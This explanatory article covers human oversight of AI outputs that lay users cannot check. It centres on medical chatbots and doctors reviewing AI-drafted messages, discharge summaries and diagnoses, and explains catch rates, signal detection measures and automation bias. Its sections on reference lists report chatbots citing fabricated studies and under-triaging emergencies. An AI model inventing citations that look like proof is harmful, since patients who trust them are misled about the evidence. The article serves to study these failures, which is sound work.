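# Human oversight and verification of AI outputs that lay users cannot check

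## What checking an AI output involves and how its success is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people monitor what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. Verification is the narrower task of testing whether a particular output is right. Both matter most when the output goes to a lay user, someone who cannot judge it themselves, such as a patient reading a diagnosis or a traveller with a translation into a language they cannot read. Lay users depend on someone or something else to check the output. A person who does this checking, usually a specialist, is called a reviewer.

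A case that came to light in January 2026 shows the position of lay users who cannot check an AI output. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. The technology site Stuff (2026) reported that experts had told The Guardian this was the exact opposite of the right advice and might raise patients' risk of dying. Google then switched the summaries off for certain medical searches. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a public log of AI incidents, classifies the case as actual harm rather than just a hazard, in an explanation labelled "AI generated".

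Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?* contradicts the advice to cut down on fat. It states that patients don't need to avoid any foods because of the disease, and that those who have lost weight should avoid low-fat products and cook with butter, ghee or full-fat milk. Anyone who opened that page would have found the mistake in a minute. But a patient has to suspect an answer before looking it up, and the wording of this one gave no reason to, since cutting down on fat sounds like what doctors usually recommend.

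A language model writes equally fluently whether or not its facts are right, so fluent wording is no evidence of accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers train and grade models in ways that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much like an exam that gives no marks for a blank answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models fabricate most about rare concepts. This is a problem in medicine and law, which use many rare and specialised terms, and where people consult a model because they lack the expertise themselves.

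*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that users overestimate how accurate language models' answers are, and that longer explanations raise users' confidence even when the answers are no better. Liao, Lombrozo and Russakovsky had people think aloud while using a model, then ran a controlled experiment with 308 participants. They found that explanations, inconsistencies within those explanations, and cited sources affect how much people rely on an answer. Of these, only a cited source gives the reader something outside the text to check, and only if the reader opens it.

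### Three kinds of check

An expert can judge an answer from what they already know. A dietitian who works with pancreatic cancer patients would have questioned the advice about fat without looking anything up. This kind of check depends on the expert's knowledge and how attentive they are that day, and every answer takes specialist time.

A verification procedure is a fixed series of steps for testing an output against something outside it, such as a source, a record or a formal rule. For the diet answer, the steps might be to find current patient guidance from a recognised charity or hospital, locate the passage on fat and compare it with the answer. Someone with no medical training could do that. But a procedure tests only what its steps cover, and it works only if a trustworthy source exists.

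Human-in-the-loop approval gives a person authority over an AI output, which they must approve, correct or reject before it takes effect. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay on the psychology of oversight, describes two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI tool, DocBot, to draft treatment plans. AutoMedica carries out the plans automatically, while doctors at BetterTogether review them and may change them. Patients may well prefer BetterTogether, but requiring a review doesn't determine how the doctors carry it out. They might weigh the plan against their own knowledge, look things up, or just click "approve". If they have no authority to change the plan, their approval increases trust in it but doesn't make it more accurate. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing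 harm.

### Kinds of error

A careful lay user can spot errors that are visible in the text itself, such as a summary that gives a patient's age as 54 in one line and 45 in another, or a column of figures that does not add up. Other errors can be found only by checking an outside source. The sentence about high-fat food was grammatical, and rereading it would not have exposed the error. A neatly formatted reference to a court case that never took place is just as hard to catch from the page alone.

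An answer can also do harm by leaving something out, even if every statement in it is true. Many people with pancreatic cancer take capsules of digestive enzymes (pancreatic enzyme replacement therapy), and Pancreatic Cancer UK tells them to take more with a higher-fat meal. If an AI answer recommended high-fat food without mentioning the enzymes, a reviewer who only checked whether each claim was true would pass it. To notice the omission, the reviewer needs a mental or written list of what a complete answer contains.

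In medicine, at least, most severe AI errors are omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants of them. Specialists had rated the possible actions in each case beforehand. Recommending an inappropriate action counted as an error of commission, and leaving out an appropriate one as an error of omission. Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error with the potential for severe harm, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The six models in *IatroBench* (2026) also scored higher for harm from omission, with averages between 0.79 and 2.28, while none scored above 0.61 for harm from commission. The consultation cases are better evidence because they came from ordinary practice, whereas a benchmark designed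 to detect omissions will tend to find them.

### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and residual error rate

To measure how well a check works, researchers need the ground truth, which is the correct answer against which they score an output or a reviewer's verdict on it. One way to get it is to plant a known number of errors in outputs; researchers then count how many the reviewers notice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a test of how well people work with an AI assistant. The researchers first instructed the model to state a falsehood, but it refused in all five attempts, so their software now inserts the errors after the model has replied. They plant both omissions and unsupported additions because earlier studies found that both are common in machine-written summaries.

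Three rates come out of such a count:

- The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the check identifies as wrong.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the check wrongly rejects.
- The residual error rate is the share of all outputs that are still wrong after the check.

In a hypothetical case, a reviewer with a catch rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10% checks 1,000 AI answers, 50 of which are wrong. The reviewer catches 20 errors, misses 30 and rejects 95 of the 950 correct answers. If every rejected answer is replaced with a correct one, the residual error rate is 3%, down from 5% before review.

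That is a generous assumption. In-Mind notes that human oversight sometimes introduces errors into accurate outputs, and raises the case of doctors who are right in 80% of cases overseeing a tool that is right in 90%. Suppose the reviewer in the example replaces all 115 rejected answers and gets one in five of the replacements wrong. The 23 wrong replacements and the 30 missed errors add up to 53 errors, more than there were before anyone checked.

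Overall accuracy is also a poor measure. This reviewer reaches the right verdict on 875 of the 1,000 answers, while someone who approved every answer without reading it would be right on 950.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Neither the catch rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. Signal detection theory uses both rates to measure separately how well a reviewer tells wrong answers from right ones and how readily the reviewer rejects answers. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the theory as a framework for studying human oversight of both inaccurate and unfair outputs.

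The theory assumes that each case gives the observer some amount of evidence, and that the observer responds once the evidence passes a threshold, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain. For a reviewer, the evidence is the impression that something is off. Wrong answers give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap: some wrong answers look fine and some right ones look odd. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, then

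d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the catch rate, F the false-alarm rate and z the inverse normal function, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, and smaller proportions become negative numbers).

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. At zero, the reviewer rejects right and wrong answers equally often, which is no better than chance. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive value means that the reviewer leans towards approving, and a negative value towards rejecting.

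In the invented example, z(H) is −0.25 and z(F) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.0 and c about 0.8. This reviewer has a modest ability to tell wrong answers from right ones and a clear lean towards approval. With the same ability and no lean, the reviewer would catch about 70% of the errors (35 of 50) and reject about 30% of the correct answers (nearly 290). Whether that would be better depends on how much harm a missed error and a needless rejection each do.

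Low sensitivity and a badly placed threshold need different remedies. Instructions or incentives can make a reviewer stricter, but they cannot supply missing information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, distinguishes between whether the relevant cues are accessible to the person and whether the person can detect them. A patient who has only the text of the diet answer, and no medical knowledge, has no cue to detect, so the patient's d′ for errors of that sort is close to zero, however hard the patient tries.

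A catch rate can be misleading without a false-alarm rate, as an experiment with AI reviewers shows. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit restaurant recommendations. In each of 19 tasks, the recommended restaurant either met all of the customer's requirements or broke exactly one, and the models were always shown a customer review that exposed the breach. The researchers varied the recommender's account of its own checking, from none at all to a step-by-step walkthrough. The pooled catch rate hardly moved, from 99.3% to 100%, but the most susceptible model's false-alarm rate climbed from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew more detailed. That model had a nearly perfect catch rate while rejecting almost everything. The display was partly responsible, since false alarms fell sharply, though not to zero, once each customer review named the restaurant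 it described. The two Anthropic models barely shifted.

Peh and colleagues guard against the same mistake when they test people. They place true but surprising statements beside the planted errors and count "correcting" a true statement as a failure, because people could score well on a test that counted only catches by being overly suspicious. They also deal with catch rates of 0% or 100%, which often occur in tests with few planted errors and make z infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of errors, so five catches out of five count as 5.5 out of 6, or about 92%.

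Suppose the AI improves and only 5 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. The same reviewer has the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, so d′ and c do not change, but the experience of reviewing changes a great deal.

| | 50 of 1,000 answers wrong | 5 of 1,000 answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 20 | 2 |
| Errors let through | 30 | 3 |
| Correct answers rejected | 95 | about 100 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 17% | 2% |
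| Residual error rate, if all replacements are right | 3% | 0.3% |

The reviewer now removes two errors but also disputes about a hundred good answers, so almost every alarm is false. The remaining error rate is very low, almost entirely because the AI has improved.

Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold, which rises with the ratio of correct to wrong answers and falls as missed errors become more serious relative to false alarms. With the example's numbers, the reviewer's threshold is right for the original batch if a missed error is about nine times as serious as a false alarm. For the improved batch, the same threshold is right only if a missed error is about 90 times as serious. So a reviewer who sees mostly good output has a sound reason to become more lenient, which makes the few remaining errors more likely to get through.

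### Second reviewers and automation bias

One way to strengthen a weak check is to add a second reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors, and a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, both will miss 16% of errors (40% of 40%). If they miss the same errors, the joint miss rate stays at 40% and the second reviewer adds nothing. Real pairs can fall in between: a correlation of 0.5 between their misses gives a joint miss rate of 28%. Breast screening programmes that have two radiologists read every scan rely on each catching some of what the other misses. Adding a reviewer can also increase false alarms. If one objection is enough to reject an answer, two independent reviewers who each wrongly reject 10% of correct answers will together reject 19% of them.

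Reviewers miss the same errors when they consult the same faulty source, when they share a gap in training, or when one of them sees the other's verdict first. An expert and a lookup procedure are a more promising pair than two experts with the same background, because they tend to fail for different reasons. The problem is worse when the second reviewer is an AI. Language models favour text they generated themselves, so Peh and colleagues advise that an AI marking largely AI-drafted work should come from a different model family. Even then, models from two companies may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages.

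Human reviewers of an AI output also all see the same output, which can sway them in the same direction. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and to overlook evidence against it. The idea developed in the 1990s, when the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied how people use automated cockpit aids. In simulated flights, people missed faults that the automation had not flagged and followed automated prompts that their other instruments contradicted.

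In signal detection terms, automation bias can raise the decision threshold, c, so that the reviewer wants stronger evidence before rejecting an output. It can also lower sensitivity, d′, if the reviewer stops opening the sources that would reveal an error. Accuracy figures may show neither change. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that two designs of an AI tool for analysts can produce equal accuracy even though one of them shifts the threshold at which people act. A high approval rate does not prove automation bias, since nearly all the outputs may be right. The test is whether reviewers approve wrong outputs when evidence of the error is available to them.

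Limited evidence suggests that incorrect AI advice can mislead doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that people read medical images much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were incorrect, and that wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. These findings come from single studies or from studies with design limits, and Sánchez concludes that they do not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

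## Patients using medical chatbots without a doctor

When patients ask a chatbot about a symptom, usually nobody else checks the answer. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to the editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* cites the West Health-Gallup Center's estimate, from a US survey, that about 14 million people had skipped a doctor's visit because of something an AI told them. These people judged a medical answer good enough to act on, but the figure doesn't measure harm, because some of the visits may have been unnecessary.

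### Telling a wrong answer from a right one

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), later published in NEJM AI, tested the language model GPT-3 on 150 patient questions that doctors had answered on the website HealthTap. Four physicians voted "yes", "maybe" or "no" on whether each AI answer was accurate. 56% of the AI answers passed, meaning that nobody voted "no" and at most two voted "maybe".

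The 300 lay participants were split across three experiments. In the first, they guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than tossing a coin. In the second, 96 people who didn't know the source of the answers rated ten each:

| Answer written by | Rated valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
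| AI, labelled accurate | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, labelled inaccurate | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants rejected 13% of the inaccurate AI answers and 5% of the accurate ones. Their pooled ratings give a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about 1.4, which means they had little ability to tell the two apart and a strong tendency to approve answers. They rejected doctors' answers more often than inaccurate AI answers. The differences in willingness to follow the advice were not statistically significant.

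An answer with three votes of "maybe" and one of "yes" was labeled "inaccurate", so some people who accepted such answers were hardly wrong to do so, and lay users may be somewhat better judges than a d′ of 0.5 implies. The participants were also only imagining themselves as the patient.

Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand, which may explain part of the result. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drain. GPT-3 replied that surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to, which sounds like sensible caution to someone who has never heard of the condition.

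Denecke and Gabarron (2026) surveyed 115 lay users for *But it sounded confident*. Participants rejected 58% of the inaccurate answers and 14% of the accurate ones, for a d′ of about 1.3. The task was easier than it is in life, because an AI tool wrote the wrong answers to order and participants saw three answers to each health problem, so they could compare a bad one with two good ones. Denecke and Gabarron judged which answers were accurate themselves, without asking a clinician. The share of inaccurate answers that participants rejected ranged from 77% for heartburn to 42% for both chest pain and headache with visual disturbance, though missing an error about chest pain can do far more harm than missing one about heartburn.

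People who felt confident about understanding health information trusted the answers about as much as everyone else did. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion, so a line telling patients to consult a professional won't reliably get them to do it.

The chat format can make false claims more believable. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people four health claims, presented as a news article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Most people could tell true from false overall. But they found the false claims, such as that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication, more credible in the ChatGPT and forum versions than in the article. Since the forum had the same effect, the conversational format may matter more than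 any particular trust in AI.

### Asking the right question and acting on the answer

A patient can also come to harm without missing an error in a chatbot's answer. In February 2026 Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford published a randomised trial in Nature Medicine in which members of the public worked through medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name the likely condition and choose what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. AFP's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) lists the models used as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. A control group used search engines or other methods of their choice.

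The trial had 1,298 participants. Tested alone, the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, as Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, report. Only about 45% of chatbot users chose the right next step, by AFP's account, which was no better than the control group. (NPR's report gives 43%.)

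These people clearly struggled because of how they and the chatbots communicated, not because medical knowledge was lacking. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that users often didn't know what information the model needed, and that small changes in wording produced very different answers. Many replies also mixed good advice with bad, and users struggled to tell them apart. AFP adds that some people misunderstood the advice or ignored it.

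The NPR report *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes two users with the same headache scenario. One typed that it was "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot told them to go straight to the emergency room. The other left out that phrase, and the chatbot told them to take aspirin and stay home, even though the condition was life-threatening.

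This failure calls for a different remedy from an error in the chatbot's text. Aspirin and rest may be good advice for the headache that the second user described. An expert who read only that conversation might have approved the advice, and it might also have passed a check against a medical reference. The error arose because the user's description was incomplete, so preventing it requires somebody to ask about what the user left out.

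Doctors ask for information patients haven't offered when they take a history. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the history alone led to the final diagnosis in 66. In July 2026, they tested whether chatbots using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do the same. One of their four invented patients opens with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". Later messages reveal that the patient has diabetes, has skipped insulin and is breathing abnormally, which together suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a medical emergency. None of the three models began by asking about chronic illness or regular medicines, and all three gave home-care advice.

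Across the four cases, the models offered home-care advice in 9 of 12 first replies before the patient had answered any questions. Only for chest pain did all three models open with emergency warnings and questions. They were least careful with complaints that sounded harmless, where patients are also least likely to question the advice. Four cases are too few to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

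Other people's opinions can distort an answer in the same way. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 960 prompts to test the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. When a prompt mentioned family or friends playing down the symptoms, the tool's advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6).

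### Reference lists that look like proof

In a study published in BMJ Open in April 2026, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues tested chatbots' health answers and the sources a cautious patient might ask for. In February 2025, they put 50 questions on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, half of the 250 answers were problematic, meaning that they could plausibly lead a lay user to ineffective treatment or harm. About a fifth were highly problematic.

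Those rates don't describe everyday use, because the researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. One question was how much raw milk a person should drink for health benefits, which assumes there are benefits. Patients do ask such questions, though, and the chatbots declined to answer only two of the 250.

The results on references are harder to blame on trick questions. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports a median completeness score of 40% for references. Jeukendrup, a co-author of the study, writes in *When AI gets health questions wrong* that no chatbot produced a complete and accurate reference list for any prompt. Some of the citations were invented. Jeukendrup argues that readers who see author names and journal titles assume that an answer rests on evidence. A false reference may therefore be worse than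 none for a patient who doesn't look it up.

Newer models still fabricate references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that 18% to 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, as were 10% to 58% of DeepSeek's. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which looks less impressive but doesn't give patients false evidence.

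### Whether better models solve the problem

All three of the main studies used models that are now old, as OpenAI said of the Oxford trial when NPR asked for comment. Newer models make fewer factual errors in some tests. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a test of chatbot answers about a wrist injury published in November 2026, found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. The researchers judged none of the 44 answers potentially harmful.

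Results on urgency are less reassuring. In the ChatGPT Health test, the tool underrated 52% of emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, and reports that they often downgraded urgent cases and gave non-urgent advice when they should have asked for more information.

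Part of the measured failure comes from the tests. Some make the model choose a single letter for the level of urgency and don't let it ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared that format with natural replies in five newer models. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1% with natural replies, which still left about three in ten wrong.

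More accurate models would reduce the number of wrong answers patients accept, even if patients got no better at catching errors. GPT-3 got 44% of the answers wrong by the physicians' loose standard in Shekar's study, or 440 in every 1,000. If patients catch 13% of these, they accept about 383 wrong answers. With a model that gets 20 in 1,000 wrong, the same patients would accept about 17, though they would still miss 87% of the errors.

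Patients may well miss more errors after a long run of good answers, since they, like reviewers, have reason to relax. The remaining errors are also likely to be less obvious, such as advice that would be right if the patient weren't taking a particular medicine. In Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*, the outside researcher Marvin Kopka said that chatbots can give fairly good recommendations but lay users cannot tell which ones are right.

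Better models could help more with the other failure, because developers can change whether a model asks questions. When Hua and colleagues told the models to establish the facts before giving advice, none of the 12 first replies offered home care too early. However, only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medicines in its first reply. The instruction still took some of the burden off the patient, who can't be expected to know which facts matter.

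### What a patient can still check

A patient can test an answer for consistency by asking again in a new conversation with different wording. If one reply recommends the emergency room and another recommends aspirin, the patient can tell that something is wrong without knowing any medicine. Agreement between replies is much weaker evidence that they are right. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* used settings that made a model's answers more repeatable, but the model still underrated cases with warning signs.

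Patients also cannot rely on a second chatbot to check the first. In 2024 researchers invented an eye condition called bixonimania and put fake papers about it online, one of which stated that it was entirely made up. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that within weeks chatbots were citing the condition as real. A second model may also be more likely to accept a false answer if it is written in medical language. In a test described by Live Science, 20 models accepted false health claims about 9% of the time when the claims were in casual language and 46% of the time when they were in the style of a clinical note.

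Patients can check sources too, if they open them. Searching for a paper's title will usually show whether the paper exists, but it takes more training to see that a real paper doesn't support the claim. It is easier to look up the condition on the website of a recognised health service, such as the UK's National Health Service, than to check the chatbot's references. This works for general facts, like the advice on fat and pancreatic cancer, but less well for a symptom the patient can't name.

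Urgency is the most useful thing for patients to check, because checking it doesn't require a diagnosis. Health services publish plain-language lists of warning signs, and patients can compare these with their own symptoms, including any they forgot to tell the chatbot. Given how often the tools underrated emergencies, it makes sense for patients to go to hospital if the chatbot recommends it, but not to stay home with a warning sign because the chatbot is reassuring. This will lead to some needless visits, since the models in *CARE-Bench* often recommended seeing a doctor for problems that people could have treated at home.

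## Doctors reviewing AI-written messages and AI diagnoses

A doctor who reads an AI's answer before the patient does has medical training, access to the record and the authority to change the text, all of which the patient lacks. Hospitals already rely on doctors to approve AI-written messages and discharge papers, and some doctors consult chatbots about diagnoses. Doctors catch some of the AI's errors, but when researchers counted the errors, doctors had often missed more than they caught.

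### From the patient's message to the doctor's reply

Many health systems let patients write to their doctor through a patient portal, a secure website tied to their medical record. Some now have a language model draft the reply. The software gives the model the patient's message, sometimes with extracts from their record. The draft goes to the doctor's inbox, not to the patient, and the doctor can send it as it stands, edit it first, or delete it and write their own.

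Hospitals that tried AI-drafted replies with real patients mostly used the medical records system Epic, often with OpenAI's GPT-4, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. Clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all those they used. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of 75 health professionals in New York, reports that they used 19.4% of the drafts. The software there drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered.

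The risk to patients from AI-drafted replies depends on how often errors remain in the drafts that doctors use. Researchers have to know where the errors are to measure this. Low use of the drafts is little evidence of safety. Ignoring a bad draft protects the patient as well as correcting it does, but doctors may also skip a draft because it is long-winded or because the message needs no reply.

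### Four planted errors

In a study published in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area answer 18 patient messages in a simulated inbox. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that the doctors could edit before sending. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, describes the errors planted in four of the drafts. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency that chatbots have also underrated.

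Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors missed each error, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one doctor corrected all four. With so few participants, the true miss rate for an error that 13 of the 20 missed could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, but even 43% is poor for a safeguard.

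Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four per draft must have edited the text but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have counted those replies as checked.

The four errors call for different checks. Software could compare every drug name in a draft with a list of licensed medicines, and a clerk could compare vaccination advice with the current official guidance. The drafts about the blood clot and the sick child were harder to check because their errors were omissions. To catch an omission, a doctor has to work out from the patient's message what might be wrong, with a plausible answer already on the screen. Five doctors caught the one in the draft about the child. The other 15 would have sent the stomach-virus advice in a doctor's name, which gives a parent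 even less reason to question it than if it came from a chatbot.

Ninety percent of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that vigilance dropped because most of the drafts were fine, and that overworked doctors welcome any tool that might lighten their workload. Their experiment didn't test these explanations against each other. It also had no group of doctors answering the same messages without drafts, so we don't know how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis on their own.

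### Which errors doctors notice in discharge summaries

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), posted in October 2026, reports a trial that used real patients and the AI's own errors. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving an emergency department to one of two groups. Staff assembled the discharge documents from a standard template for one group, and a language model running on the hospital's own computers drafted them for the other. The final analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

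Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support in the record (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly (27%). Both rates come from the same doctors reading the same documents, and a combined rate of 55% (24 of 44) would have hidden the difference.

The doctors' knowledge of the case may explain both results. Someone who has just examined a child will probably notice a sentence about something that never happened. But a wrongly expanded abbreviation corresponds to something in the notes, and a doctor who knows what the letters meant may read the intended meaning into the wrong words. In an invented example, "OM" can stand for otitis media, an ear infection, or osteomyelitis, a bone infection. A family reading the summary at home has only the expanded version. Here too, a procedure could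 work better than closer reading. The software could expand only abbreviations that have a single meaning on a hospital-approved list and leave the rest for the doctor.

The remaining errors seem to have been minor. Assessors found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records, and families understood the AI-assisted documents about as well as the conventional ones. However, finding no serious errors in 58 AI-assisted records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and the trial covered only one department.

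At NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, senior doctors caught errors in discharge summaries that residents, who are doctors still training in a specialty, had missed. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that residents edited a smaller share of AI-generated summaries, and that the senior doctors who then reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts. NYU Langone has since linked every fact in a summary to its source. The links make a wrong expansion or an invented detail quicker to check, but they don't help reviewers find facts that the model left out.

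Doctors can also delete information that belonged in the text. In a South Korean study, six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 cases by hand and also edited AI drafts for them. Judges scored the edited notes 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.03 for the handwritten notes and 4.34 for the unedited drafts, according to the urgent-care journal JUCM. Editing therefore made the drafts slightly less complete, which may be a trade-off for shorter notes.

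### The time that checking takes

Hospitals adopted AI drafting of replies to patients to save doctors time, but careful checking takes up some of that time. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much editing the drafts need. They used 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care clinicians at a rural US health system, most of them to train models. For the tests, they compared AI drafts with clinicians' own replies to the same messages.

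A specially trained language model compared each draft with the clinician's own reply, sentence by sentence. Content in both texts counted as something the clinician could keep, content only in the clinician's reply as an addition they would have to make, and content only in the draft as a deletion. The best commercial model in the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered 43% of what the clinicians wrote, but only 20% of its own text matched their replies, so a clinician would have had to add more than half of the reply and delete about four-fifths of the draft. Weighing additions and deletions equally, the researchers estimate that the best models would cut editing by 25% to 26%.

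Clinicians differ from one another as much as they differ from the AI. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it reduced the editing by only 24%. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from personal judgement and style, and a heavily edited draft may contain no errors. Review is also harder to score because a patient's message has no single correct reply to compare against.

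Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models without special training or prompting did so in 2% of theirs, a difference that matters for safety. The models gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, against 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and felt constantly sick. The AI's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medicine. The doctor replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Chatbots that patients use on their own also tend to answer before asking enough questions, but without a doctor there to ask the missing ones.

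The Dartmouth team warns that doctors may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies themselves. Its study didn't time anyone, but the team plans to do that next. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes an NYU study that measured time and found a saving of about 20 seconds per reply. Measured savings were inconsistent across the studies in the scoping review, although many clinicians felt that their workload had eased. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the Dartmouth study, guesses that drafts help substantially only when doctors have to edit less than 30% of the text.

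A saving of 20 seconds, or 7%, implies that a reply takes nearly five minutes. Looking up the current vaccination guidance or opening a child's blood results could easily take longer than 20 seconds. So a doctor who looks up even one fact to check a draft may be no faster than before, and a hospital that judges the tool by time saved gives its doctors a reason not to check.

### Training doctors to expect errors

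When a doctor asks an AI about a diagnosis, the patient sees only the doctor's conclusion. A wrong suggestion from the AI could change that conclusion. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested for this effect in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026).

The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and their usual reference sources, and could ignore either. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three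 of the six patients.

Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to. They gave marks for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
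| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the 14-point gap in reasoning scores would be about 28 points on the flawed cases alone. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was probably larger still.

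However, no group worked without AI, so part of the gap could come from correct advice raising one group's scores rather than wrong advice lowering the other's. The trial shows that doctors didn't filter out the errors, but not how many doctors would have done better without the tool.

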